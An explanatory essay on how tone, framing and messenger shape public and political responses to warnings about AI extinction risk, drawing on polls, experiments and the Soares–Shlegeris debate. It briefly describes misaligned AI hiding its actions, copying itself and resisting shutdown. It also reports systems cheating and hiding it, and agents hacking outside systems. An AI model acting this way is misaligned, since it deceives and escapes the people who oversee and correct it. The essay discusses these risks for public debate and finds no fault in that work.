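# How the tone and framing of warnings about AI affect the people who hear them

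## What counts as a good or bad response to a warning about AI

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think that advanced versions of it could kill all or nearly all humans, a possibility they call extinction risk. "Existential risk" is a wider term that also covers a permanent loss of human control. People who want to warn the public disagree about whether to state the danger flatly or tentatively, whether to assign blame, and whether to lead with extinction or with nearer harms such as lost jobs, harm to children, bias and fraud. They also disagree about whether the warnings so far have worked, partly because they define success differently. It might mean a prime minister's reply, a shift in the polls or a hundred million views of a post.

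### The danger argument and the 2023 statement

The argument is that companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI more intelligent than all of humanity, and nobody yet knows how to make such a system's aims reliably match people's. A system with other aims could hide what it was doing, copy itself and resist attempts to switch it off. If AI were by then improving AI faster than humans could follow, people might not get a second try. People could also use powerful AI against each other. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes both the loss of control and this second danger, in which AI makes it easier to create biological or chemical weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were getting better at relevant skills such as working autonomously.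 Because the warning is mostly about machines that do not exist yet, listeners have to take much of it on trust.

The argument that AI poses a risk of extinction had circulated among researchers for years before it reached a wide public. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed it. So did the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed.

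The Center for AI Safety said its *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to "open up discussion" of the most severe risks, which people found hard to raise, and to let experts see how many others shared their concern. By that standard, it could succeed without making voters more afraid. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, reposted it and replied that his government was "looking very carefully at this". STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports that he also wanted worried people to feel reassured. A campaigner could count his reply as a success, because a head of government took up the subject, or as a failure, because he tried to calm people down.

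### Claim, framing, tone and messenger

People arguing about whether a warning was well put often confuse what the speaker claimed with how the speaker went about it. Even one sentence can make two claims. The 2023 statement implies that AI could cause extinction and that preventing this deserves priority over most other things. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked at why some Americans disagreed with the statement and found that 23.4% of them rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Others thought that different threats were more imminent, which is an objection only to the second claim.

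Framing is the choice of which aspect of a subject to put first, such as extinction, jobs or fairness. Tone is the attitude a speaker shows towards the claim and the listener, such as confidence, doubt, contempt or alarm. The 2023 sentence is dry, while the title of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is very blunt. They also make different claims, since "a risk" does not mean the same as "everyone dies", and critics of a blunt speaker should be clear about whether they object to the tone or the claim. The messenger is whoever delivers the warning. The organisers of an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe looked well beyond scientists for signatories. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, described a list that also included celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders.

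Outside a laboratory, all of these change at once. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and within days the post had over 100 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg's main explanation is timing, because by September a majority of Americans had turned against the building of data centres and were ready to hear criticism of the industry. That may be right, but there were other differences. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Leike's best-known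 complaint, that safety had come second to "shiny products", was also milder than Coxon's accusation. We can't tell from view counts which of these differences mattered, or whether the people who read or shared a post believed it.

### Voters, officials and AI researchers

A 10% chance of catastrophe can mean different things to different listeners. In a laboratory, it can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but outside it, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out, almost nobody would board a plane with those odds. Hinton has put the chance at 10% to 20%, yet told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", so someone who hears his figure as a measured failure rate takes it as more certain than he meant. Researchers' own estimates also vary widely. Axios lists estimates from 99.99%, by the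 safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, down to the view of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Advocates also want different things from each audience. They mostly want voters to give the issue salience, or rank it high compared with others. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that elites and institutions largely settle policy on low-ranked issues, whatever the public would prefer. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

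Officials can act without that pressure, as Sunak did, if they feel free to speak. A warning can widen the Overton window, the range of positions a person can state in public without being dismissed as extreme, for politicians even if most voters notice nothing. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". His comment is evidence of what senators can now say, but it is much weaker evidence of how they will vote.

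AI researchers can also influence AI development by refusing work, resigning or signing public statements. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, according to Lichtenberg. A message that wins over voters by condemning the companies could lose the sympathy of the people who work there.

### What studies measure

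Most studies of warnings measure one or more of five outcomes: belief, worry, support for policies, preference between messages, and action. In the data, these outcomes do not form a sequence that starts with belief and ends with action.

Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the statement came out. It estimated that 59% of the population agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, and that 68% worried at most "only a little bit" about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Many people therefore agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but worried little about AI day to day. When asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, people gave an average of 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%, so a campaigner and a sceptic could each quote an accurate figure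 that supported their view.

Worry is no easier to measure. If a pollster asks how concerned you are that AI will end the human race, you might answer according to how likely you think it is or how bad it would be. YouGov found that the order of possible causes of extinction was somewhat different when people rated likelihood than when they rated concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, describes a related problem. Their first study asked what AI was "capable of causing", and they came to suspect that the question mixed up likelihood with impact. They separated the two in their later studies.

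Public support for regulating AI depends heavily on the measure proposed. In late September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. But only 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. Advocates of standards therefore have little need to frighten people further. Most of the public, including many people who are already worried, would still need persuading to support a halt.

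Asking people which messages they prefer measures something different, because it compares messages with each other and not with silence. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages on six themes and gave 1,063 Americans 15 rounds of choices. In each round, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method is good at ranking messages, and extinction ranked last. But the ranking doesn't show whether any message would influence people, because some message has to come first and another last regardless of how many of the 18 are effective.

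Action means things like signing a petition, contacting a representative, giving money or voting. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people act, but they had people choose between sentences on a screen, and those choices can at best predict action. Messages about jobs ranked highest, but focus group participants who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected them with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

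### Why a control group matters

In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, party, temperament and prior fear of AI. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message is the likely cause. The effect is the average answer in the group that saw the message minus the average answer in a control group that did not.

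The third and largest of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in June 2024, had 4,800 American participants. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in framing but as little as possible in tone. They also registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and corrected for the likelihood that a few of so many tests would look significant by chance. The setup is somewhat artificial, because reading five headlines in an online survey is much less exposure than months of news, rebuttals and arguments with relatives.

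Surveys taken before and after an event have no control group, so anything else that happened in between could account for a change. Between Rethink Priorities' polls of Americans in April and June 2023, the share who did not worry about AI at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. In the same period, the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger, and there were weeks of other AI news. Rethink Priorities did not attribute the change to the statement, and thought there might have been no real change at all.

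Changes in wording can do even more damage. In April, an estimated 66% of the public called extinction from AI "not at all likely" on a scale of verbal options. In June, when the question asked for a percentage, half gave 15% or more. Someone comparing the two results would conclude that the public had become far less complacent in under two months, when the new question may explain most of the difference.

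### Backfire and polarisation

A message backfires when it moves listeners away from the view it argues for, compared with similar people who did not hear it. It has not backfired if a listener is unmoved, or strongly dislikes the speaker but still becomes more worried. The experiments discussed later bear on how often messages backfire. One possible cause of backfire is reactance, the resistance that arises when people feel that a message is trying to take away their freedom to decide. "You have no right to ignore this" is more likely to provoke reactance than "here is why I am worried".

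Other causes involve party politics, where three similar terms describe different things. Affective polarisation is growing dislike between supporters of rival parties, whatever their views on policy. Negative partisanship is political behaviour driven more by dislike of the other party than by liking for one's own, as when someone votes Republican mainly to keep Democrats out. Negative polarisation happens when a group turns against a position because people it dislikes hold it. For example, a Republican who favoured AI safety laws might turn against them because Democrats took them up. The trigger is a party cue, a signal of which party backs a position. Political scientists have run experiments on such cues for other issues.

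To see how these patterns look in data, suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, both score 5 on a 0-to-10 scale of worry about AI. The changes below are differences from control groups that did not hear the warning.

| Change in A | Change in B | Average change | Gap between A and B afterwards | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | The groups moved in parallel |
| +0.8 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.8 | They polarised without backfire |
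| +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 | 1.2 | The message backfired in B |

An average rise of 0.4 can mean that the warning persuaded everybody a little or that B ignored it. In the bottom row, the average rises even though B's score falls, so a researcher who never split the sample would report a modest success. If B had twice as many people as A, the same two changes would average zero, since (0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0, and the researcher would report that the warning did nothing. The scores also don't explain why B's score fell. To tell reactance from negative polarisation, a researcher would have to keep the words the same and change the speaker.

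Real polls can resemble the middle row. Since 2023, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has risen from 42% to 61%, while the conservative share has gone from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. These before-and-after figures have no control group, so they cannot show that any warning caused the split, and a one-point drop is not a sign of backfire.

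The best row for an advocate depends on their goal. An advocate who needs volunteers next month might settle for the middle row, because A supplies them, while one who wants a law or treaty to outlast a change of government has reason to prefer the top row.

People who take the danger seriously disagree about how to warn others about it. Some want speakers to state it as plainly as they believe it, while others think that treating it as obvious insults listeners who have reasons for doubt. They disagree about whether to open with extinction or with jobs and children, and about how likely either choice is to backfire. They also argue over whether the speakers come across as condescending, self-interested or hungry for status, and whether to condemn the people who build AI or try to win them over. In the United States, they have to decide how to campaign when many voters know their political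 enemies better than their own side's policies, and whether they can keep AI danger out of partisan conflict.

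## The case for stating the danger plainly

Nate Soares wants people who fear that AI will kill everyone to say so "loudly and often", perhaps especially if they work on policy. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, and he wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. He made the case in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), a blog post that appeared about two and a half months before the book and asked readers to pre-order it. He thinks the honest message on this subject is also the effective one, so he rejects the common criticism that he loves honesty and won't admit that it reduces influence.

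### Why Soares thinks hedging fails

Soares's first reason is that people are very good at picking up social cues. If you seem ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, your listener learns that the belief is shameful. If you treat it as a serious and widely shared concern, they are more likely to take it seriously too. Soares thinks much of the embarrassment rests on a factual mistake. He has the impression that people in Washington often treat the doubts of Yann LeCun and a few others as the scientific consensus and their own view as a fringe one, even though Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and some of the most cited researchers in the field say there is a real problem. One person who replied to the post had found that sounding ashamed when they talked about the danger made them come across as an "intellectual smartass" and not as someone who was worried.

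Soares also objects to the common practice of raising a danger that sounds more respectable than the one the speaker is worried about. Someone deeply worried about superintelligence might meet a member of Congress and talk instead about terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. The member may then work on the wrong problem or drop a half-formed thought about superintelligence. A member who would have agreed about superintelligence may also become an opponent because they dislike the milder proposal. Listeners can often tell that the speaker is holding something back, which Soares calls "fishy". A speaker who returns a year later to say that everyone is on track to die has already lost some credibility.

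Soares suspects that so many people make this mistake because they confuse "I would be uncomfortable saying this" with "this would go over badly". They avoid the plain statement, or signal that they find it weird as they make it, so they never learn how a listener would have taken it. If he is right, success stories would be rare even if plain speech works well, so his theory is harder to refute from past experience. Anyone can still test it by speaking plainly and seeing what happens.

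Soares is just as critical of the argument that even a very small chance of extinction deserves attention because the loss would be so large. A commenter on the post pointed out that people regularly hear claims like this and have learned to ignore them. The commenter also reads the comments under sceptical articles, and found that many people think the whole case for AI safety takes this form and regard it as a trick. Soares says that, with a few exceptions, people who have studied the subject don't think the chance is tiny. A speaker who believes the danger is substantial but argues that it matters "even if it's unlikely" is using a weak argument in place of a strong one.

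### Courage in content, not rudeness in tone

Soares uses "courage" to mean saying plainly what you think the real problem is. He accepts that seeming arrogant or overconfident annoys people and can cause a backlash. When talking to a senator, he suggests saying that the senator doesn't have to agree, stating the belief, offering to go through the reasons, and proposing to work together in the meantime wherever their interests overlap.

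Soares's examples of courageous statements include calling the race to superintelligence "ridiculously risky" and saying "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He also includes an AI developer who says that every AI company should ideally shut down, but that he is building superintelligence anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. Soares thinks the developer may be a bit cowardly in his conduct, but not in saying this. His examples of cowardly statements include saying that we can all agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons, and saying that companies put civilisation at risk "in some unlikely but extreme cases".

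Those last two sentences are neither false nor foolish. Soares calls them cowardly only when the speaker believes something much worse. A person whose main fear is bioweapons could say the first without cowardice, so Soares's standard doesn't require anyone to adopt MIRI's views. One commenter who disagrees with Soares on many subjects endorsed this part of his advice, and suggested that a more moderate person could say without embarrassment that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

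Another commenter noticed that the courageous examples are all "I" statements, which leave the listener free to disagree, while the cowardly ones press the listener to agree ("we can all agree"). If the commenter is right, a mild claim phrased the second way could provoke more reactance than an alarming one phrased the first way. Nobody in the discussion had tested this, but it is a good reason not to assume that softer content feels softer to listeners.

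The standard is harder to apply to recommendations about what to do. Soares suspects that people get stuck on whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90%, and sound vague to officials even though they are quite sure the situation is reckless and should stop. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who argued with him under the post, said he knew of nobody who hedged with officials for that reason. He separately objected to treating the danger as obvious. A third participant, writing from the 25% position, couldn't honestly say "this should stop" without specifying how, because a badly run halt might leave the world worse off.

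### The dinner and the endorsements

In late 2024 Soares had dinner with an elected official and encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning they gave was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, and superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years. The guests told Soares afterwards that they were surprised, and he says they have spoken more plainly at later meetings, with good effects.

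The guests clearly misjudged what this official was ready to hear. But the official already held the view, so the story doesn't show that plain speech changes minds. Shlegeris took it as evidence about which beliefs go over well, not about how to say them. People have also suggested to Soares that such officials are probably saying what they think their supporters want to hear. Soares has been collecting anecdotes like this one but can't share the details of many, so outsiders can't tell how often officials at such dinners were unreceptive.

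The endorsements for the book are better evidence, because they are public and Soares explained how he got them. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. If only one in five such people were willing to praise the book, the chance that at least five of seven would do so is about 0.5%. If half were willing, it is about 23%. The result is evidence against general scorn, but the calculation treats the seven as a random draw, and Soares and Yudkowsky chose whom to ask.

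Famous people who got an unsolicited email, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, mostly didn't reply, and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Almost everyone the authors reached through a distant personal connection took the subject seriously, and most of them endorsed the book, as far as Soares could remember. He had tried to keep a table of all the attempts, but it "quickly devolved into chaos".

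The people who endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's blunt book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also differed in how much of it they accepted. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security adviser, plainly accepted its central claim, writing that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Three others praised the book without plainly accepting that claim. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote that the issue "demands our attention", and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended the book as an account of risks that AI "could pose". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but thought his doubt might be a failure of imagination.

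Soares says the endorsements would have surprised him even if he had picked out only the best ones. They do suggest that respectable people are willing to be publicly associated with a claim like this. But Bernanke might also have praised a milder book, so to show that plain speech works better than cautious speech, Soares would need a comparison group of similar people who received one.

The politicians' responses are also hard to interpret. Most elected officials the authors approached declined to comment. Some praised the book in private, but at the time of the post, no member of Congress who had done so was willing to endorse it publicly. Private praise carries no political risk, and their public silence suggests that in mid-2025 they still expected saying the same thing on the record to hurt them politically.

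### The dispute over SB 1047

Soares's main example of caution going wrong is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Some of his friends helped draft it, and he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose rules with real force. The first drafts had only "the faintest of teeth", the legislature weakened the bill further before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

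One of those friends concluded that Soares's advice had been completely wrong. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and that watering it down a little more might have saved it. Soares concluded that the bill's mildness had hidden the point. As evidence he cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and JD Vance, who said it would "entrench the tech incumbents". He thinks these politicians believed they were looking at regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. He can see why, since people who really believed that everyone was going to die would be expected to ask for more than annual reports.

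In the remarks Soares quotes, Cruz and Vance were talking about regulation in general, so we can't infer from them how either man read this bill. Another commenter doubted that stating the motive would have mattered much, because experienced politicians judge a bill by its likely effects, knowing that laws often have effects their sponsors didn't foresee or openly disavowed.

Shlegeris thought a more restrictive bill would have been less likely to pass, because opponents would have found it easier to attack and fewer people would have called it a step in the right direction. He couldn't see which opponents would have supported the bill if it had been stronger. A stronger version surely wouldn't have won over the AI companies and venture capitalists who lobbied against the bill and, he thought, probably persuaded Newsom to veto it.

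Soares replied that he had wanted a different kind of bill, not the same one with a few more restrictions and some talk of extinction. Its text would have stated that it addressed a danger described by scientists and industry leaders, and its provisions would have targeted that danger directly. He had no strong view on whether it would have passed. He recalls saying at the time that his version was less likely to become law but would do more for the public conversation, though he admits this could be hindsight.

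The veto of SB 1047 can't settle the argument, because both sides would have expected it. One side thinks even a mild bill was too controversial, and the other thinks a mild bill gives a governor no reason to defy the industry. They disagree about two bills that nobody put to a vote, one milder than SB 1047 and one much more explicit. Soares himself says that the veto "didn't actually discriminate" between his view and his friend's.

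They are also judging by different outcomes. Shlegeris thinks SB 1047 itself would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, so losing it was a real loss. Soares thinks its effect on the debate was somewhere between neutral and quite bad. He thinks it may have turned Cruz and Vance against AI regulation and hardened Newsom's position, and that it implied nobody could talk about AI killing everyone and be taken seriously. Two campaigners could agree on every fact about SB 1047 and still give opposite advice if one mainly wants laws soon and the other mainly wants to change what people can say.

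Lawmakers have since tried both approaches. In September 2026 Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, a modest measure that OpenAI supported, according to Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026). Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a blunter federal bill, which would ban artificial superintelligence and set up an agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Only the modest bill has become law, but this supports Soares's friend only weakly, since a ban would face stiff opposition however its sponsors described it.

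### How reviewers took the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Many people were therefore willing to buy a book with that title, though sales don't show how many finished it or changed their minds.

The book's tone divided even reviewers who share its authors' fears. Transformer's *Book Review* agreed that AI companies must stop at some point and that the core arguments are fairly intuitive, but called the writing "unbearably smug and self-satisfied". The reviewer thought the style failed to "project competence", a serious problem for authors who demand drastic policies, and that these flaws undermined the message. The reviewer also conceded that tastes vary and that even some critical reviewers found the book extremely readable.

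Some sympathetic readers found arrogant the same book that Soares had cited as proof that people respond well to courage. He could fairly answer that smugness is a fault of tone and that his argument was about content, but tone and content are evidently harder to separate in a 230-page book than in a sentence to a senator.

Some of the complaints were about the content itself, and a politer tone would not have answered them. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to halt AI development, and they say explicitly that countries should be prepared to bomb data centres to enforce it. In his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says that this follows from their beliefs and resembles ordinary arms control, but he would have limited it to one sentence because hostile critics delight in quoting it. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 25% but still recommends the book to ordinary readers.

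Alexander also notes that each side has concluded that the message it already wanted to give is the most persuasive one. People who favour gradual measures sincerely believe in them, and they also think a moderate message preserves their access to government, industry and universities. MIRI sincerely believes that only a halt would be enough, and it also thinks the public is tired of evasive language and might respond to an unambiguous case. This coincidence is a reason to give somewhat less weight to Soares's confidence in plain speech, and to his critics' confidence too.

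Clara Collier was less willing to welcome the book just because it might draw attention to the danger. In *More Was Possible*, Collier argues that the details of how AI might take over matter because different accounts lead to different policies, and that the authors barely defend their own account. Collier also couldn't guess whether the book would convince the general readers it was written for. The same caution applies to all the reviews, since critics who have followed these debates for years are a poor guide to how newcomers react.

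Still, the reviewers did argue about the claim itself. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* held that when a book says we are all going to die, the only question that matters is whether it is right. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* for Lawfare, a publication on national security and law. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* described the authors as trying to make the belief less embarrassing, which is very close to what Soares had set out to do. By his account, SB 1047 never got opponents to discuss extinction.

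### Plain speech or AI progress?

Shlegeris explained Washington's growing receptiveness differently. He thought the Overton window had moved "almost entirely as a result of AI capabilities getting better". On this view, officials who had watched the technology improve found the arguments easier to believe and were more willing to say so, and blunt speakers were getting credit for a change that would have helped anyone making those arguments, bluntly or not.

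Soares agreed that progress had some effect but doubted it was the main cause. He had been meeting congressional staff since the summer of 2023, and their response was a large part of why he suggested writing the book. The dinner came before two widely noticed developments, OpenAI's o3 model and the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also thought that stories of AI systems cheating and hiding it, or avoiding shutdown, had changed minds at least as much as raw capability had. Someone had to tell members of Congress those stories, and he guessed that the blunt messengers had moved them the most.

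His dates rule out DeepSeek as the whole explanation, but AI progress remains a possible explanation because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both appeared by the spring of 2023, before his first meetings. Stories of AI misbehaviour are also partly a product of progress, since people had less to report about weaker systems. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window, but added that success in 2025 doesn't mean the same approach would have worked in 2023.

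Officials have become much more outspoken since the private praise of 2025. Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 was about as blunt a warning as anyone could give. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within days. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Cruz, whom Soares had cited as a sign that the message wasn't getting through, pointed on television to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks".

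The change also followed other events. AI agents had recently gone rogue and hacked outside systems. VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that OpenAI's leaders had described AI as entering a scary, uncontrollable phase only days earlier. In July, two months before Coxon's post, Senate Majority Leader John Thune had told Reuters that a bill he was writing would address "catastrophic risks". Coxon was also an unusual messenger because he had given up his equity in Anthropic to speak out. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the change was due to the blunt wording.

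Blunt warnings did not persuade everyone. One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon rejected the warning, so the former security officials who praised the book may not be typical of those now in office. President Trump was not concerned about the danger either, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

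The computer scientist Cal Newport reacted in a way that neither Soares nor his critics had predicted. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport denies that AI companies know how to build superintelligence and calls the Anthropic employees who spoke out "far too weird" to act reasonably. Yet their statements finally led him to call for intervention against the companies. He didn't believe the warning, but he took it as evidence that the people giving it were reckless. A study that measured only belief would have missed the warning's effect on him.

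Vance is the hardest case for Soares. In 2025, after reading AI 2027, a scenario about AI escaping human control, Vance was asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of hand. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real danger rather than treating AI as just another industry. By that standard, September 2026 was mixed at best. Early in the month Vance saw "spiritual dark energy" around AI (Lotz, 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*). A week after Coxon's post, he called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). At the end of the month, IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* quoted him complaining of "doomerism", though he took the cybersecurity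 risks seriously.

Vance had heard the danger stated about as plainly as possible, and he still suspected a business motive. Soares had blamed that suspicion on the mildness of bills like SB 1047, but it may have had more to do with the AI companies themselves calling for rules by then.

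## The case against treating the danger as obvious

Buck Shlegeris agreed with Soares that people who fear AI shouldn't sound ashamed of their fear, but he objected to the word "obvious". *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* originally included the advice to share concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible", and its audio narration still has that wording. Soares has since rewritten the line to advise speakers to remember how straightforward, sensible and widely supported the key points are, but two sentences later he kept the advice to act as if AI is "an obvious serious threat".

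Shlegeris had discussed a similar problem years earlier in *Taking pleasure in being wrong* (2022), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview that covered whether to pad claims with caveats or to use a tone that matches, or even exaggerates, the strength of one's beliefs. In his reply to Soares, he warned readers to be somewhat skeptical of his advice because he and Soares both get mixed reviews for how they come across.

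### Five kinds of statement

Shlegeris thinks you should talk differently depending on what your audience already thinks. He listed five kinds of statement:

1. Statements the audience already agrees with.
2. Statements it already disagrees with.
3. Statements it hasn't thought about but will agree with as soon as it does.
4. Statements it hasn't thought about and won't have much of an opinion on when it hears them.
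5. Statements it has heard about and feels unsure of.

He didn't give an example of each, but polls suggest two. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll favoured independent safety standards for AI companies, so a speaker can treat that idea as common ground. Fewer than a third chose halting the development of powerful AI, so anyone who calls a halt the obvious answer disagrees with most of an average audience.

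Engineers train modern AI systems instead of programming each step, so they can't fully explain what the systems do. Many people have probably never considered this, but most would accept it once they heard it. But a newcomer who hears that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to resist shutdown may not know what to think. And someone who has followed the public arguments between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun may know the case for extinction risk well and still be unsure about it.

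The same statement can also seem obvious to one listener and wrong to another. Rethink Priorities estimated that 26% of Americans disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement, so a speaker who called it obvious to a hundred average Americans would have been addressing about 26 who rejected it.

Shlegeris tries to mark these differences with his words and tone of voice, presenting "AI is a huge deal" as easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff".

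### Why "obvious" can end a conversation

Shlegeris thinks people are more comfortable with a speaker who understands what they currently believe. If you treat a contested claim as obvious, your listener starts to wonder whether you think they are an idiot, are very confused about how many people agree with you, or are an ideologue. It also becomes harder for them to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?", because asking now means either looking slow or starting an argument.

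If he is right, the speaker loses listeners' sympathy and also doesn't learn what they object to. Listeners who keep an objection to themselves never get an answer to it, and the speaker may mistake their silence for agreement.

Speakers can be confident in themselves without calling the danger "obvious", which is a claim about what listeners should already believe. Shlegeris thinks not sounding ashamed is mostly a special case of being personally confident. He values confidence because it shows listeners that the speaker will be fine however they respond, so they can relax and share their true objections.

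Shlegeris offered himself as an example of this mistake. Someone had criticised him in a blog post for acting, during a talk, as if weird beliefs were obvious. He had meant to explain his views more than to persuade anyone, and had hoped the audience would push back and discuss their objections. He thinks this didn't come across because he hadn't signalled clearly enough that he wanted pushback. We have only his account of the talk, which shows that his manner bothered at least one critic, but not that it made anyone less worried about AI. It does show how easily a speaker can misjudge how he comes across, since Shlegeris seems to have discouraged the conversation he wanted.

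### What Soares meant, and what they still dispute

Soares agreed with much of this. He wrote that considering what the other person believes is usually kind and helpful, and that nobody should "condescend about the obviousness" of the danger or pretend to find something obvious when they don't.

Soares had a different mistake in mind. He meant speakers who sound vague to officials because they are preoccupied with internal disputes, such as whether the risk is 90% or 25%, or whether things might go fine because we are all living in a simulation. Someone who leans towards 90% may hedge just to avoid seeming overconfident to the people at 25%. Soares thinks both camps can see that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and he wants speakers to start with that.

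Another participant suggested that the two men were talking past each other. Shlegeris was discussing how confident or obvious to make a claim sound, while Soares was discussing "frank futuristicness", the participant's term for how openly you describe the strange future you fear. You can be tentative and extremely frank, for example by telling lawmakers that you aren't certain but see a 50% chance of a superintelligence that might turn all the matter in the universe into paperclips. You can also be very confident while saying almost nothing about the future you fear, for example by insisting that AI companies obviously need more rules because vaccine makers have to run clinical trials. The participant thought most people are much less frank than they should be.

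That accounts for a good part of the quarrel, but some of the disagreement is real. Shlegeris said that people who had worked on SB 1047 would happily call it ridiculous that AI companies lack constraints that might help mitigate extreme risks. That sentence sounded firm to him, but Soares thought it was itself cowardly. He argued that "risks" is a word for unlikely outcomes, and that someone who sees a car hurtling towards a cliff should shout "STOP", not propose a talk about "gravity risks". He also complained that the sentence lets a speaker treat the danger as tiny one day and large the next.

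They also disagree about how far to adapt to the listener. Shlegeris could only interpret Soares as telling people to say how the issue looks to them, regardless of the Overton window or the listener's preferences. He called the strong version of that advice "obviously false", but allowed that it might suit Soares, given his personality, and perhaps many or most of the people they both know.

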